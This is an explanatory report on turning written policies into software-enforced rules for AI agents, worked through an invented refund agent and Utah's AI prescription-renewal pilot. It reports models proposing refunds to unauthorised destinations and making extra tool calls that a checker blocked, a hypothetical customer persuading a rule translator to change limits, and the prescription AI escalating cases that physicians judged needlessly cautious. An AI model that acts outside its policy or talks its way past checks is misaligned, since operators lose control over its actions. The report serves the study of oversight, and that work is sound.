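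The shop also has to decide how readily the model should send a refund to a person. Suppose 1,000 refunds a week meet the fixed conditions and five of them need a person's review. At the error rates Anthropic measured on real actions, a two-stage check would catch about four of the five and stop about four harmless refunds. The quick stage alone would catch nearly all five but stop about 85 harmless ones. At $6 a review, using only the quick stage would add about $485 a week in false alarms and prevent roughly half a wrong refund, worth at most $80. That wouldn't be worthwhile if only money were at stake, but it might be for reports of injury. The shop would have to measure its own error rates, because Anthropic's come from programming.

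A model that can only flag claims for review cannot help with claims that are escalated needlessly, such as the one for the honest customer's cracked kettle. The shop could add a fixed rule that lets the agent handle claims supported by a photograph, up to a small amount, unless the model flags them as suspicious. Suppose an audit shows that the agent would wrongly pay at most 10% of the claims the model doesn't flag, and that staff looking at the same photographs make mistakes in 5%. If a review costs $6, the break-even amount is $6 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05), or $120, so the agent could refund the $35 kettle. The limit on refunds per account would still apply, since some customers will discover that a photograph is enough to get a refund.

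Until the shop adds such a rule, its cases would be divided like this:

| Request | Fixed conditions | Checking model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unopened $90 toaster, return logged | Met | No objection | Not needed |
| Unopened $80 heater, customer mentions a fire | Met | Objects | Decides on the refund and reports the possible fault |
| Unopened $1,400 camera, return logged | Amount too high | Not needed | Checks the record and decides |
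| Cracked $35 kettle, photograph only | No logged return | Not needed | Judges the photograph |
| Dead customer's refund, to a relative's card | Different card | Not needed | Checks who is entitled to the money |

Posner would also leave close calls to people, for a reason unrelated to accuracy: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." A customer who disagrees with the decision about the kettle can ask the employee to explain it and can complain to a manager. A model can also give an explanation, but Posner points out that it may not be the real reason for its answer.

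The shop should keep the queue short enough for staff to read each case properly, and look for questions that recur. Reviewing 100 photographs of broken kettles at $6 each costs the shop $600, as much as a rule would have cost.

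## Writing the conditions as rules that software enforces

If the shop puts its conditions only in the agent's instructions, the agent will probably follow them most of the time. But the model receives those instructions as text, alongside the customer's messages and the results of earlier tool calls, and it may still propose a $400 refund. Unless other software checks that proposal, the payment system will pay the refund.

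### What changes when software checks each call

Surapani and colleagues argue that a prompt cannot enforce rules. They accept that training makes models propose fewer unauthorised actions, which leaves less for other software to catch. But a trained model may still fail to comply, and it leaves no record of its decisions that an auditor could check.

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) measured how often capable models break a policy they have been given. Their system, FORGE, checks each tool call against written rules before the call runs. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had an online shop's full policy in their instructions while they served simulated customers. FORGE still blocked 153 tool calls across 131 of 1,368 conversations. In 24 of those calls, the agent tried to send a refund somewhere other than the original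 payment method or a gift card, the only destinations the policy allows.

FORGE gives a reason each time it blocks a call, and the agents still completed the customer's task in 108 of the 131 conversations. In a related test with an airline's policy, the median check took less than a millisecond. Models released since then may need blocking less often, but without a check the shop would discover each lapse only after the money was gone.

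FORGE's guarantee holds only if every action the agent can take goes through the check and the facts the check receives are accurate. Where the shop places the check affects both. Surapani and colleagues explain that a check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass, while one close to the payment system is harder to bypass but may receive little more than a credential and an amount. The shop can put the check directly in front of the payment system, give the payment credential only to the check, and have it look up the order and warehouse records itself. If the agent also has a tool for issuing vouchers, that tool needs its own rule.

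### The refund policy in pseudocode

Pseudocode has the structure of a program but uses ordinary words. The version below contains the shop's eight conditions, the daily limit and the separate model's objections. The $160 comes from the cost of a review and a cautious estimate of the agent's error rate.

```
WHEN the agent proposes a refund (order, item, amount, card):

ALLOW it only if all of these are true:
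   1. The order exists in the order system and belongs to
      the account the customer wrote from.
   2. The product is on the eligible list.
   3. The amount is in US dollars, above $0 and at most $160.
   4. The amount is at most the price paid for the item,
      less any earlier refund.
   5. The warehouse log shows this item from this order:
      status = received, seal = unbroken.
   6. The carrier collected the return at most 30 days
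      after delivering the order.
   7. Counting this refund, the account has at most 2 refunds
      in 30 days, totalling at most $250.
   8. Counting this refund, all copies of the agent together
      have refunded at most $10,000 in 24 hours.
   9. The money goes to the card used to pay for the order.
  10. No bank dispute, fraud review, product recall or
      legal complaint is open.
  11. The checking model does not flag the refund.

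  IF a line is false, ESCALATE and give its number.
  IF a value is missing or a lookup fails, ESCALATE and name it.

  IF ALLOWED: reserve the amount, wait 24 hours,
  check every line again, then pay exactly that amount.
```

Lines 7 and 8 have to count each refund only once. After the 24-hour wait, the payment system already lists the reserved refund. If the software added the amount again, a $160 refund would count as $320 towards the $250 limit, and every refund above $125 would fail its second check.

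Suppose three requests arrive one after another, and each meets every line that the table leaves out:

| | Toaster | Coffee grinder | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount (line 3) | $90 | $120 | $60 |
| Seal in the warehouse log (line 5) | Unbroken | Unbroken | Blank |
| Other refunds to the account in 30 days (line 7) | None | One, of $140 | None |
| Agent's other refunds in 24 hours (line 8) | $6,400 | $6,490 | $6,490 |
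| Result | Allow | Escalate, line 7 | Escalate, seal missing |

The toaster refund brings the day's total to $6,490. The software reserves the $90, repeats its checks the next day and pays. The coffee grinder costs less than $160 and line 7 permits a second refund, but the customer's two refunds would total $260. An employee sees the line number and can decide whether two returns in a month matter. Somebody in the warehouse logged the lamp's parcel but forgot to record the seal, so an employee has to look at the box.

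The lamp would have passed if the developer had worded line 5 as "the seal is not broken", because a blank field does not contain the word "broken". Palumbo and colleagues found the same problem with a rule against sending things to unapproved destinations. When the destination field was empty, the rule did not apply because it had nothing to compare, so they added a second rule that refuses the action if the destination is missing.

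A program may also treat a missing refund history as a total of zero, so an account it could not look up seems to belong to a new customer. An empty list of disputes may mean that no dispute is open or that the finance system did not respond. The software therefore has to distinguish an empty result from a failed lookup.

### Policy languages

A developer could write these lines into the shop's ordinary software. Many organisations instead keep such rules separate and write them in a policy language. A program called a policy engine receives the facts of a request and returns a decision based on the rules. Someone can then change $160 to $150 without editing the rest of the software, and an auditor can read all the rules in one place.

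Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine. Part of the refund policy might look like this in Rego, with the enforcement point filling in the seal from the warehouse log:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.currency == "USD"
    input.amount > 0
    input.amount <= 160
    input.seal == "unbroken"
}
```

Every line inside the braces must hold. If the seal is missing, its line does not hold and "allow" stays false.

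FORGE uses Datalog, a language that researchers first developed for querying databases. Its rules can also list reasons for refusal:

```
Deny(a) :- Refund(a), Amount(a, x), x > 160.
Deny(a) :- Refund(a), not HasAmount(a).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if" and each comma means "and". The first rule refuses any refund above $160. It does nothing if the amount is missing, so the second rule covers that case. In FORGE a refusal overrides a permission, and if no rule applies, the system follows a default that the organisation sets. The shop's default should be to escalate.

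Datalog rules can also track indirect influence. A rule can block an outgoing email if the agent wrote it after reading a confidential file, even if several steps came in between. Before release, software can check the rules for contradictions and redundant rules.

### How software translates prose into rules

Few people know both the refund policy and Rego, so researchers have built systems in which language models do the translation. Most follow roughly these steps:

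1. A model finds the sentences that contain a rule and splits compound sentences.
2. It extracts the parts of each rule, such as who may do what, to what, and under which condition.
3. A model or an ordinary program writes those parts in a policy language.
4. Software checks that the result runs and tests how it behaves.

*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) applies this method to the policy language Rego. Its tool accepted 389 of 485 sentences about access to computer systems as clear enough to translate, and 371 of those produced Rego that compiled. The tool then generated test requests that each policy should allow or refuse. The policies passed 98.9% of the refusal tests and 82.2% of the permission tests. A high refusal score is easy to get because the policies refuse by default, so even an empty policy would pass every refusal test.

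Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute the failed permission tests mainly to poor tests. The passed tests are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the tool builds each test from the same extracted parts as the rule. If the model reads "nurses may view prescriptions" as "nurses may edit prescriptions", the test will confirm that nurses may edit them. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to separate test writing from rule writing, possibly by having another model or a person write the tests.

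#### Rules that are too strict

Palumbo and colleagues added more checks when they translated an airline's customer service policy into Datalog. They number every requirement in the text, and a coverage check finds any requirement without a rule or rule without a requirement. To check the meaning, a model describes each rule in prose without seeing the original sentence, and the system compares the description with that sentence. Finally, the translated policy's decisions on tool calls from recorded conversations must match a model's verdicts.

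They ran this process five times and tried each resulting policy on three new tasks, five times per task. Agents succeeded in 67% to 100% of the trials under the translated policies, depending on the translation, and in all of them under a policy written by people. Seven of the eight failures involved the same cancellation, which the airline should have allowed. The airline's policy requires a covered reason, such as illness, only if the customer relies on travel insurance to cancel. The main error was that the translation required such a reason from everyone.

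That error remained because the recorded conversations contained three attempts to cancel and the model had classified all three as violations, so a rule that refused every cancellation would have matched the model's classifications in all three cases.

#### Rules that are too broad

Automatic tests can almost completely miss a rule that allows more than its source text does. Habib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TEXT2NGAC*, translated requirements for health record, conference and university systems into access rules, then planted errors to see whether five automatic tests would find them. The tests check that:

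- every sentence has a rule;
- each rule connects the right kinds of things;
- no two rules conflict;
- every automatic duty has a trigger and a response;
- no rule appears twice.

The five tests caught 99.7% of 918 planted structural faults, such as deleted or reversed rules. But they caught only 11 of 120 faults (9.2%) in which a rule covered more than the sentence it was translated from, for example a patient's whole record instead of an identification number. If a translator turned "refund kettles" into "refund kitchen goods", the tests would probably miss the error, because the broader rule is still well formed.

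*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) describes a later system that handles this error much better. Its model only fills in a fixed form, and ordinary code turns the form into rules without using a model. The system writes each rule back as an English sentence, and a separate model call compares that sentence with the original. This check caught 109 of the same 120 over-broad rules and wrongly flagged 2.3% of 610 correct permissions.

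The system translated 95.7% of 714 real sentences faithfully, according to the researchers, who marked the translations without knowing which system produced them. Its checks sent 75 sentences to a person, including 26 of the 31 with errors. In three of the five errors that the checks missed, the translation left out a condition, which is worrying for a refund policy that consists almost entirely of conditions.

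People do not always agree on the correct translation either. A second annotator labelled sentences from the same documents by type of rule, such as a permission or an automatic duty, and agreed with the original labels at a kappa of 0.84. On the conference system, kappa was 0.70. Even when people agree on the type of rule, the rule can be worded in different ways. The later system's output matched the reference rules exactly for only 44.5% of sentences, although it was faithful for far more.

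#### A sentence with a number in it

Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, translate a car maker's policy for a voice assistant. One sentence requires the assistant to close any window that is more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. A model breaks the sentence into parts that software can use:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
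| Trigger | The agent turns on the air conditioning |
| Field to read | The position of each window |
| Comparison | More than |
| Threshold | 20% |
| Required action | Close that window |

Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the passenger's 100%, and the rear windows 0% and 10%. If the agent proposes only to turn on the air conditioning, the software sends the proposal back with two more tool calls, one for each front window. The software also predicts the effect of the agent's actions, so a plan to open all the windows halfway while the air conditioning is on would also fail.

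The full system, which includes many other checks, took part in a competition with 30 hidden tasks and three attempts at each. It succeeded on all three attempts in 53.3% of tasks, compared with 50.0% for the organisers' basic agent, a difference of one task. On single attempts, it scored 66.7% and the basic agent scored 60.0%. The full system used more than four times as much text and took 19.2 seconds per turn, compared with 3.2 for the basic agent. Bouchekir and colleagues note that their checks do nothing when no compiled rule covers a task.

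### A number that the text does not contain

The window rule works because the policy sentence specifies 20%. If the sentence had said to close windows that are "wide open", the model would have had no threshold to extract. A model translating "pay routine refunds" might invent a limit of $100. The rule would compile, and a coverage check would find a rule for the sentence. Translating the rule back into prose should expose the invented limit, but it can't reveal the right one, because the shop hasn't chosen it.

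Many official documents also contain rules that are hard to test objectively. In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) extracted rules from four documents and had a model judge whether each rule could be tested objectively. The model judged 85.7% of the rules from the US privacy rule for health records to be testable, but only 33.3% of those from Articles 8 to 15 of the EU's AI Act, which ask for such things as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A model's judgement of testability is only a rough measure, but the difference between the two documents is large.

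Sometimes the missing information exists elsewhere. Wessner and colleagues gave models vague help-desk requests and information about the organisation's users and services. The best models identified the intended access rule in up to 96.9% of cases in small networks. Some fell below 20% in large networks, but selecting the relevant part of the network first raised accuracy to as much as 98.7%. But the shop's orders and staff directory don't record how much loss it will tolerate, so better searching would not find the $160 figure.

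If a number is missing, a translator should therefore stop and ask the person responsible for refunds. Prose2Policy already does something similar when it cannot find who may act, what they may do or what they may do it to.

The policy language must also be able to express quantities. The later system of Habib and colleagues cannot, so it could not store the $160 limit even if the text contained it. It can record other conditions, but the program they used to enforce the rules cannot check them. The ordinary export turned these conditions into comments, so 98 of 715 permissions applied whether or not their conditions were met. The shop's rule "refund the item if it has come back" would become "refund the item". The researchers recommend a stricter export that leaves out conditional permissions until other software can check their conditions.

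### When a model writes the rules that govern it

If the refund agent translated its own limits into software rules, one misreading would affect both the refunds it proposed and the refunds the software allowed. Even an enforcement point that worked correctly would then apply the wrong rule. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy matches what people intended. A translator that also read customers' messages would be riskier, because a customer might persuade it to change the rule for everyone.

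The car assistant comes close to this arrangement. At the start of a conversation, a model compiles the policy into the rules that then govern the assistant. This may be acceptable for catching windows left open, where an imperfect reminder is better than none, but it is a poor way to set a spending limit. FORGE requires a fixed policy before the agent starts, which keeps translation out of the enforcement step but makes it harder to adapt to unforeseen tasks.

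Using a different model to judge the translation only partly solves the problem of shared misreadings. Palumbo and colleagues used the same model to translate the airline policy and to judge the translation, and they acknowledge that if it misread the policy the same way both times, the check would show no disagreement. Habib and colleagues repeated their back-translation check with a judge from another family of models. The original judge had found 26 of the 31 errors, and the new judge found 24. Together they found 27, and both missed the other four.

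The agent's developers can still use a model to draft the rules. A person with authority over refunds then has to approve the draft, and the agent must have no way to change it afterwards.

### Tests before release

The manager who approves the refund policy may not be able to read Rego. A separate model, or a person who has not seen the original policy, can describe each line of code in plain English, and the manager can compare the descriptions with what the shop decided. An eleven-line policy is short enough to compare in full, so the shop does not need software to choose which lines a person reads.

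If a model translated the policy into rules, the shop can also reword the policy and have the model translate it again. When Habib and colleagues reworded sentences without changing their meaning, a single model's accuracy fell by 14 to 19 percentage points, depending on the document. If two wordings of a refund condition produce different rules, either the model has made a mistake or the condition is ambiguous.

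The coverage check is also useful for rules that people write by hand. The policies for the simulated shop and airline allow an agent only one tool call at a time, but the researchers' hand-written rules did not enforce this. Even with FORGE running, agents in the shop made more than one call in about a fifth of the turns in which they used tools.

#### Cases on each side of every limit

Mistakes in code often occur exactly at a limit, for instance when a developer writes "less than" instead of "at most". The shop should therefore test the values on both sides:

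| Line | Should pass | Should go to staff |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Amount | $160.00 | $160.01, $0, −$50, 160 euros |
| 5. Seal | Unbroken | Broken, blank, log offline |
| 6. Time to return | 30 days | 31 days, no delivery scan |
| 7. Refunds to the account | Second refund, total $250.00 | Third refund, or total $250.01 |
| 8. Agent's daily total | $10,000.00 | $10,000.01 |
| 9. Card | The card that paid | Another card, no card given |
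| 10. Open problems | Every list answers and shows none | One dispute, or no answer from finance |

The negative amount matters because a "refund" of −$50 would lower the totals in lines 7 and 8 and allow more payments. Each test should change one value and leave every other line true. Otherwise a refund of $160.01 might go to staff because of a blank seal field, and the shop would miss a fault in line 3.

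The middle column is as important as the right-hand one, because a policy that sent everything to staff would pass every test on the right, much as an over-strict rule passed the checks on the airline's cancellations.

Two tests need more than a single request. The shop should submit two refunds at the same time when the daily limit has room for only one. It should also open a bank dispute during the 24-hour wait to confirm that the second check stops the payment.

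#### A trial on past refunds

Invented cases test only the mistakes that somebody thought of. Before the agent can pay anyone, the shop should also run the policy on a few thousand past requests, using the values its systems held when each customer asked. Staff should then read every request that the policy would have paid but a colleague refused, and a sample of those that it would have escalated but a colleague paid without hesitation.

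Counting how often each line was true, false or missing helps to find mistakes in the rules. Palumbo and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption about a field can produce a rule that never applies and never causes an error message. If line 5 looks for the seal in the wrong field, somebody will notice within an hour because every refund goes to staff. But if line 10 reads the wrong list of disputes, it is always true, and nobody notices. The counts would reveal this mistake if line 10 was never false in a month with twelve recorded disputes.

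#### Approval of the final rule

After the tests, the manager should approve the exact version that will run, and the enforcement point should load only approved versions. Wessner and colleagues use a similar separation, in which a model translates the request, a fixed procedure works out the change to the rules, and the owners of the affected services decide whether to accept it.

For later changes, the most useful thing to show the manager is a list of the past refunds that would have had a different outcome under the new rule. Suppose someone proposes raising the limit in line 3 from $160 to $200. The trial might show that the agent would have paid 85 more refunds last month, totaling $15,300, including three that staff had refused. The manager can open those three files before deciding.

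## A full case: AI renewal of routine prescriptions in Utah

The refund agent is invented, but the US state of Utah has turned words like "routine" into checkable limits for a real system and has published most of the documents. In October 2025 it agreed to let software from Doctronic, a telehealth company, renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. A renewal, which normally has to come from a licensed clinician, authorises a pharmacy to keep supplying a medicine the patient already takes.

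Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can arrange temporary relief from state rules for companies testing AI. It signed the agreement with Doctronic and the state's Division of Professional Licensing. The division promised not to act against Doctronic for using software to renew prescriptions, as long as the company kept to the terms. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

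### From a "routine" refill to six conditions

Doctronic's proposal is part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which all the parties signed despite its title. The company offered to automate "routine, guideline-based" refills, and called a routine refill a "lower risk patient encounter" that could have lighter regulation. It argued that clinicians often renew these prescriptions without contacting the patient, or after asking a standard set of questions. That is a reason to think renewals are common and follow a procedure, but not that they are lower risk.

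The company also cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. People usually go to urgent care with a new complaint, so the result is weak evidence that the AI can judge whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug for another three months.

The agreement does not leave the AI to decide which refills are routine. A Utah resident's request has to meet these conditions first:

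| Condition | Source of the value |
|---|---|
| The drug is one of 192 on a list | Schedule C of the agreement |
| A licensed clinician has already prescribed it | Prescription label and Surescripts |
| The renewal is for 30, 60 or 90 days and changes nothing in the treatment | The renewal itself |
| The patient's identity is verified | An outside identity-checking company |
| The patient's name matches the one on a photographed label or bottle | The patient's photograph, which the AI reads |
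| No newer prescription has a different dose or schedule | Surescripts |

Surescripts runs a national network that carries prescription records between pharmacies and prescribers. Neither the patient nor the AI writes those records. If a doctor has changed the dose, a photograph of the old bottle would still look convincing, but Surescripts should show the newer prescription.

Only some failed conditions send the case to a clinician. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah. If the AI can't read the label or match the name, it tells the patient that it can't help and gives an email address for technical support. A patient with a smudged label therefore gets a medical review only by asking for one, which patients may do at any point.

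Once the six conditions hold, the AI interviews the patient about the drug, the illness, whether the treatment is working, side effects, other medicines, recent changes in health, allergies and symptoms. It then decides whether to renew. The agreement's wording on this decision is vague again. The AI must escalate a case that falls outside "established guidelines", raises "safety concerns" or exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity, but the agreement sets no thresholds. The agreement also allows only a "limited number" of renewals before the patient has to see a clinician, without giving the number.

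Suppose a patient taking lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, passes all six checks and then mentions that she feels dizzy when she stands up. Her dose may now be too high. The agreement doesn't specify whether one mention of dizziness is enough for escalation, so the AI has to decide. The state's main protection against a bad decision is a physician who checks it.

### How long physicians check every renewal

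Under the signed agreement, physicians review the AI's decisions in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every decision before a renewal goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, renewals go straight to the pharmacy and a physician reviews every decision afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The signed agreement set the threshold for the first phase at 250 patients, counted across all drugs. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relied on reporting by Politico in January 2026, instead gave it as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug.

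The state has since changed the rule to something close to what Becker's described. Each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office describes the old threshold as 250 prescriptions in total, but the agreement counts patients. A patient with three prescriptions would count once under the agreement and three times under the office's description.

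Counting by group is much safer. Schedule C sorts its drugs into nine classes, and the class for preventing blood clots has only five. The first 250 patients might have included very few who took any of those five drugs, yet all five would have moved to the second phase with the rest. If the new groups follow the nine classes, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group has advanced. Even then, by the rule of three, a group with no errors in 250 prescriptions could have an error rate as high as about 1.2%.

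A dangerous drug can also go unnoticed in a class of safer ones. The cardiovascular class originally had 42 entries, mostly for blood pressure and cholesterol. One was flecainide, a treatment for irregular heartbeat that can itself cause dangerous rhythms in people with some kinds of heart disease. Physicians could have reviewed 250 cardiovascular prescriptions without seeing any for flecainide.

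The agreement also sets no score that the AI must reach, though it names things to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI. The state has to approve each move to the second phase, so an official judges whether the results are good enough. A later Utah agreement, with the acne treatment company Nolla Health, does set thresholds. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Nolla's AI can advance only if physicians agree with at least 95% of its prescriptions and it misses no "hard stops", which are cases it must always send to a physician.

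### The results of May 2026

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's figures for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and physicians considered 31% of those escalations too cautious. For every 100 requests, that comes to roughly this:

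| | Physician agreed with the AI | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 66 | 6 | 72 |
| AI escalated the case | 19 | 9 | 28 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

If the AI had been acting alone, the six cases in the top row would have been wrongly admitted. The physicians wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result, but did not necessarily think the patient should stop the drug. The nine cases in the second row were needless escalations. The state welcomed this caution in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

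Doctronic's AI agreed with physicians in 91% of cases, but it recommended renewing about a quarter of the prescriptions that physicians wanted to look at more closely. Physicians wanted a closer look at about 25 of every 100 requests, so an AI that recommended renewing everything would have agreed with them in about 75. Doctronic's 91% is well above that, but it would fail the 95% test that the state later set for Nolla.

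TechTarget gives percentages but not the number of requests. If there were 250, the true rate of disagreement over recommended renewals could plausibly be between about 5% and 14%.

Some of the disagreement may come from the physicians themselves. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is a sensible comparison, but the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the patient forgot to mention a new illness and the AI did not ask, the physician would not know about it either, and both might wrongly approve the renewal. Two physicians who read the same interview could agree with each other and make the same mistake.

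The pilot's early safety record looked reassuring, although it covered only about three months. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state's web page on the pilot, reported no serious safety incidents in that time. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which physicians disagreed with its AI and rated the risk from none to "minor-to-moderate". This was the company's assessment of its own system, but the state has since started an independent evaluation. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the state concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

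In these first months, a physician could catch a doubtful renewal before the patient received the medicine. If the AI performs equally well in the second phase and each of the 1,000 patients makes one request, a physician would want more information about roughly 65 renewals that had already reached a pharmacy. In the third phase, a 5% to 10% sample would include only three to seven of every 65 such renewals. Pharmacists may still stop a renewal, since each one is marked as coming from an AI, but they would have to notice the problem themselves.

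### The doctors' objections

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, asked in a letter for the pilot to be suspended immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed. They wrote that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because the dose may need adjusting or a new drug may interact with the old one. Without that reassessment, a patient could stay on an unsuitable treatment for months or years. They also complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live.

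The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that physicians were still reviewing every renewal in advance, so patients were getting the normal standard of care. They also said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and invited the board to look at the results with them. The reply is a good reason not to suspend the first phase, but it does not settle the board's objection to the later phases, in which a patient may get the medicine before any physician has reassessed anything.

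Other medical bodies also focused on the loss of a physician's judgement. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, said in a statement quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that AI acting "without physician input" poses serious risks to patients and physicians. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave the same outlet the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash during a renewal, which means a clinician has to work out whether the drug caused it. Doctronic's AI does ask about side effects, so the disagreement is over who should interpret the answer.

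The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows that they are safe and effective. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) rejected the "low risk" label because a renewal can depend on whether a patient's condition has changed or a blood test is overdue. An average risk for all refills would not reveal either of these for a particular patient at the time of renewal.

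In a commentary that TechTarget summarises, Stanford health law scholar Michelle Mello said the contract was unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if an error injured someone. She also said the company might make large changes to the system after it was accepted, with less scrutiny than it faced at the start.

The state largely conceded the point about responsibility. Doctronic's terms of service said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. State officials proposed deleting the first clause and exempting renewals from the damages limit. The office now says that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry insurance or self-insure.

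Mello's concern about gradual expansion is harder to dismiss. The agreement covers one company and one defined task, but the office's director can amend Doctronic's proposal in writing after consulting the licensing division. The published changes have so far made the limits stricter, but the director could use the same power to relax them.

### What a dispensing record leaves out

A dispensing record lists the medicines a pharmacy has supplied. A health record also contains test results, diagnoses and clinicians' notes. Doctronic's AI checks the first through Surescripts and asks the patient about the rest. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether that was enough. The two records answer different questions:

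| Question | Dispensing record | Health record |
|---|---|---|
| Which drug and dose did the pharmacy last supply? | Yes | Sometimes out of date |
| Did a doctor tell the patient to stop taking it? | No | Usually, in the notes |
| How well are the patient's kidneys working? | No | Yes, if someone tested them |
| What is the patient's blood pressure? | No | The last reading from a visit |
| Is the patient pregnant or newly ill? | Not directly | Yes, if a clinician recorded it |

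The office defended the use of dispensing records mainly by arguing that requiring a full record from Doctronic would hold it to a higher standard than ordinary care. Emergency doctors often prescribe without a patient's full history. Telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for people they have never met, and busy clinics approve refills in batches with little individual review. Utah also lets pharmacists give an emergency refill, without the prescriber's approval, to someone whose prescription they have on file.

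The office itself identified the main weakness in the comparison: an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know them, but an AI that exchanges text messages can do neither. One critic quoted by Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril and Doctronic's AI cannot. The office also accepted that past records are most useful for treating long-term conditions, which are what the pilot covers.

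Pharmacists' emergency refills are a particularly poor comparison. They keep a patient supplied until the prescriber can be reached, whereas a Doctronic renewal replaces contacting the prescriber, who may never hear about it. Doctronic's chief executive told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company leaves patients to inform their own doctors, although it does report each refill to Surescripts. Evidence that some clinics also renew prescriptions with little information does not show that the information is sufficient.

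Refusing a renewal can also do harm, which is a stronger argument for accepting less information. The office cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because people don't take their medicines as prescribed. A patient who can't get an appointment may run out of a heart drug, which is much worse than a shop customer waiting a day for a refund. Any rule that sends more patients to physicians therefore needs physicians who are available to see them.

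The office considered these options:

- **Option A** would allow a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's health record or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment.
- **Option B** would make Doctronic recommend one of those steps on the first or second visit, and record the reason if the patient declined.
- **Option C** would change nothing.

The office recommended Option B, partly because Option A might shut out people without a regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate. But Option A would let those people take the free appointment instead. It would exclude only patients who had no retrievable record and refused the appointment, and the office did not estimate how many there would be.

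A dispensing record can show that a patient has been getting a drug and at what dose, but not whether the patient should still be taking it. For an allergy spray, the patient's own answers may be enough to decide that. They may not be enough for metformin, a diabetes drug that can become dangerous when the kidneys fail, because people can lose kidney function without feeling ill. A single rule for all the listed drugs will probably be too strict for the spray or too loose for metformin.

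### Laboratory tests and the drug list

The office's other reason for preferring Option B was that the drug list already excluded "drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring", so a full health record would add little for the remaining drugs. It cited the agreement for this exclusion, but the agreement contains no such rule. The only group of drugs the agreement expressly excludes is controlled substances. The AI's interview also covers whether the patient has completed the appropriate laboratory tests, which would be unnecessary if none of the drugs required any.

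The same memorandum contains counterexamples. Its first pages describe kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins, which lower cholesterol. The list includes metformin, five statins, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors check with blood tests.

The office may have meant drugs that need frequent tests, since the list leaves out warfarin and lithium, which doctors can keep at a safe dose only by testing patients' blood regularly. If so, the word "routine" again needs defining, because somebody has to decide whether a yearly thyroid test is routine monitoring.

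At the end of the memorandum, the office proposed new safeguards after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had criticised the list. Some of them require laboratory results for drugs that stayed on it:

| Drug | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Flecainide | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots | Ask about bleeding before every refill; limit the first supply to 30 days; require current laboratory values, a physician visit at about day 90 and "biannual" reviews after that |
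| Prednisone and similar steroids | Never renew a short course automatically; for long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic for high blood pressure | Require a blood test of salts and kidney function within 30 days of the first refill, and a physician visit at day 90 |

These are much closer to observable conditions than "clinical complexity". The bleeding questions cover signs such as unusual bruising and blood in the urine, and also recent or planned surgery. A single "yes" sends the case to a physician, so the AI no longer has to judge whether the bruising is serious. It still depends on the patient to notice and report the signs, and a patient who wants the medicine quickly has a reason not to report them.

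The steroid rule fixes a weakness in the original requirement that a drug be on the list. Schedule C generally lists a drug's name and the illnesses it treats, but not a dose or length of treatment, so prednisone qualified both for someone who takes it all year and for someone who had finished a one-week course.

The laboratory rules are less complete. They require a result on file but set no acceptable range for it. A dangerously low potassium level would satisfy the chlorthalidone rule as written, and might go unnoticed until the physician visit at day 90. The office also did not define "current", and "biannual" could mean twice a year or every two years.

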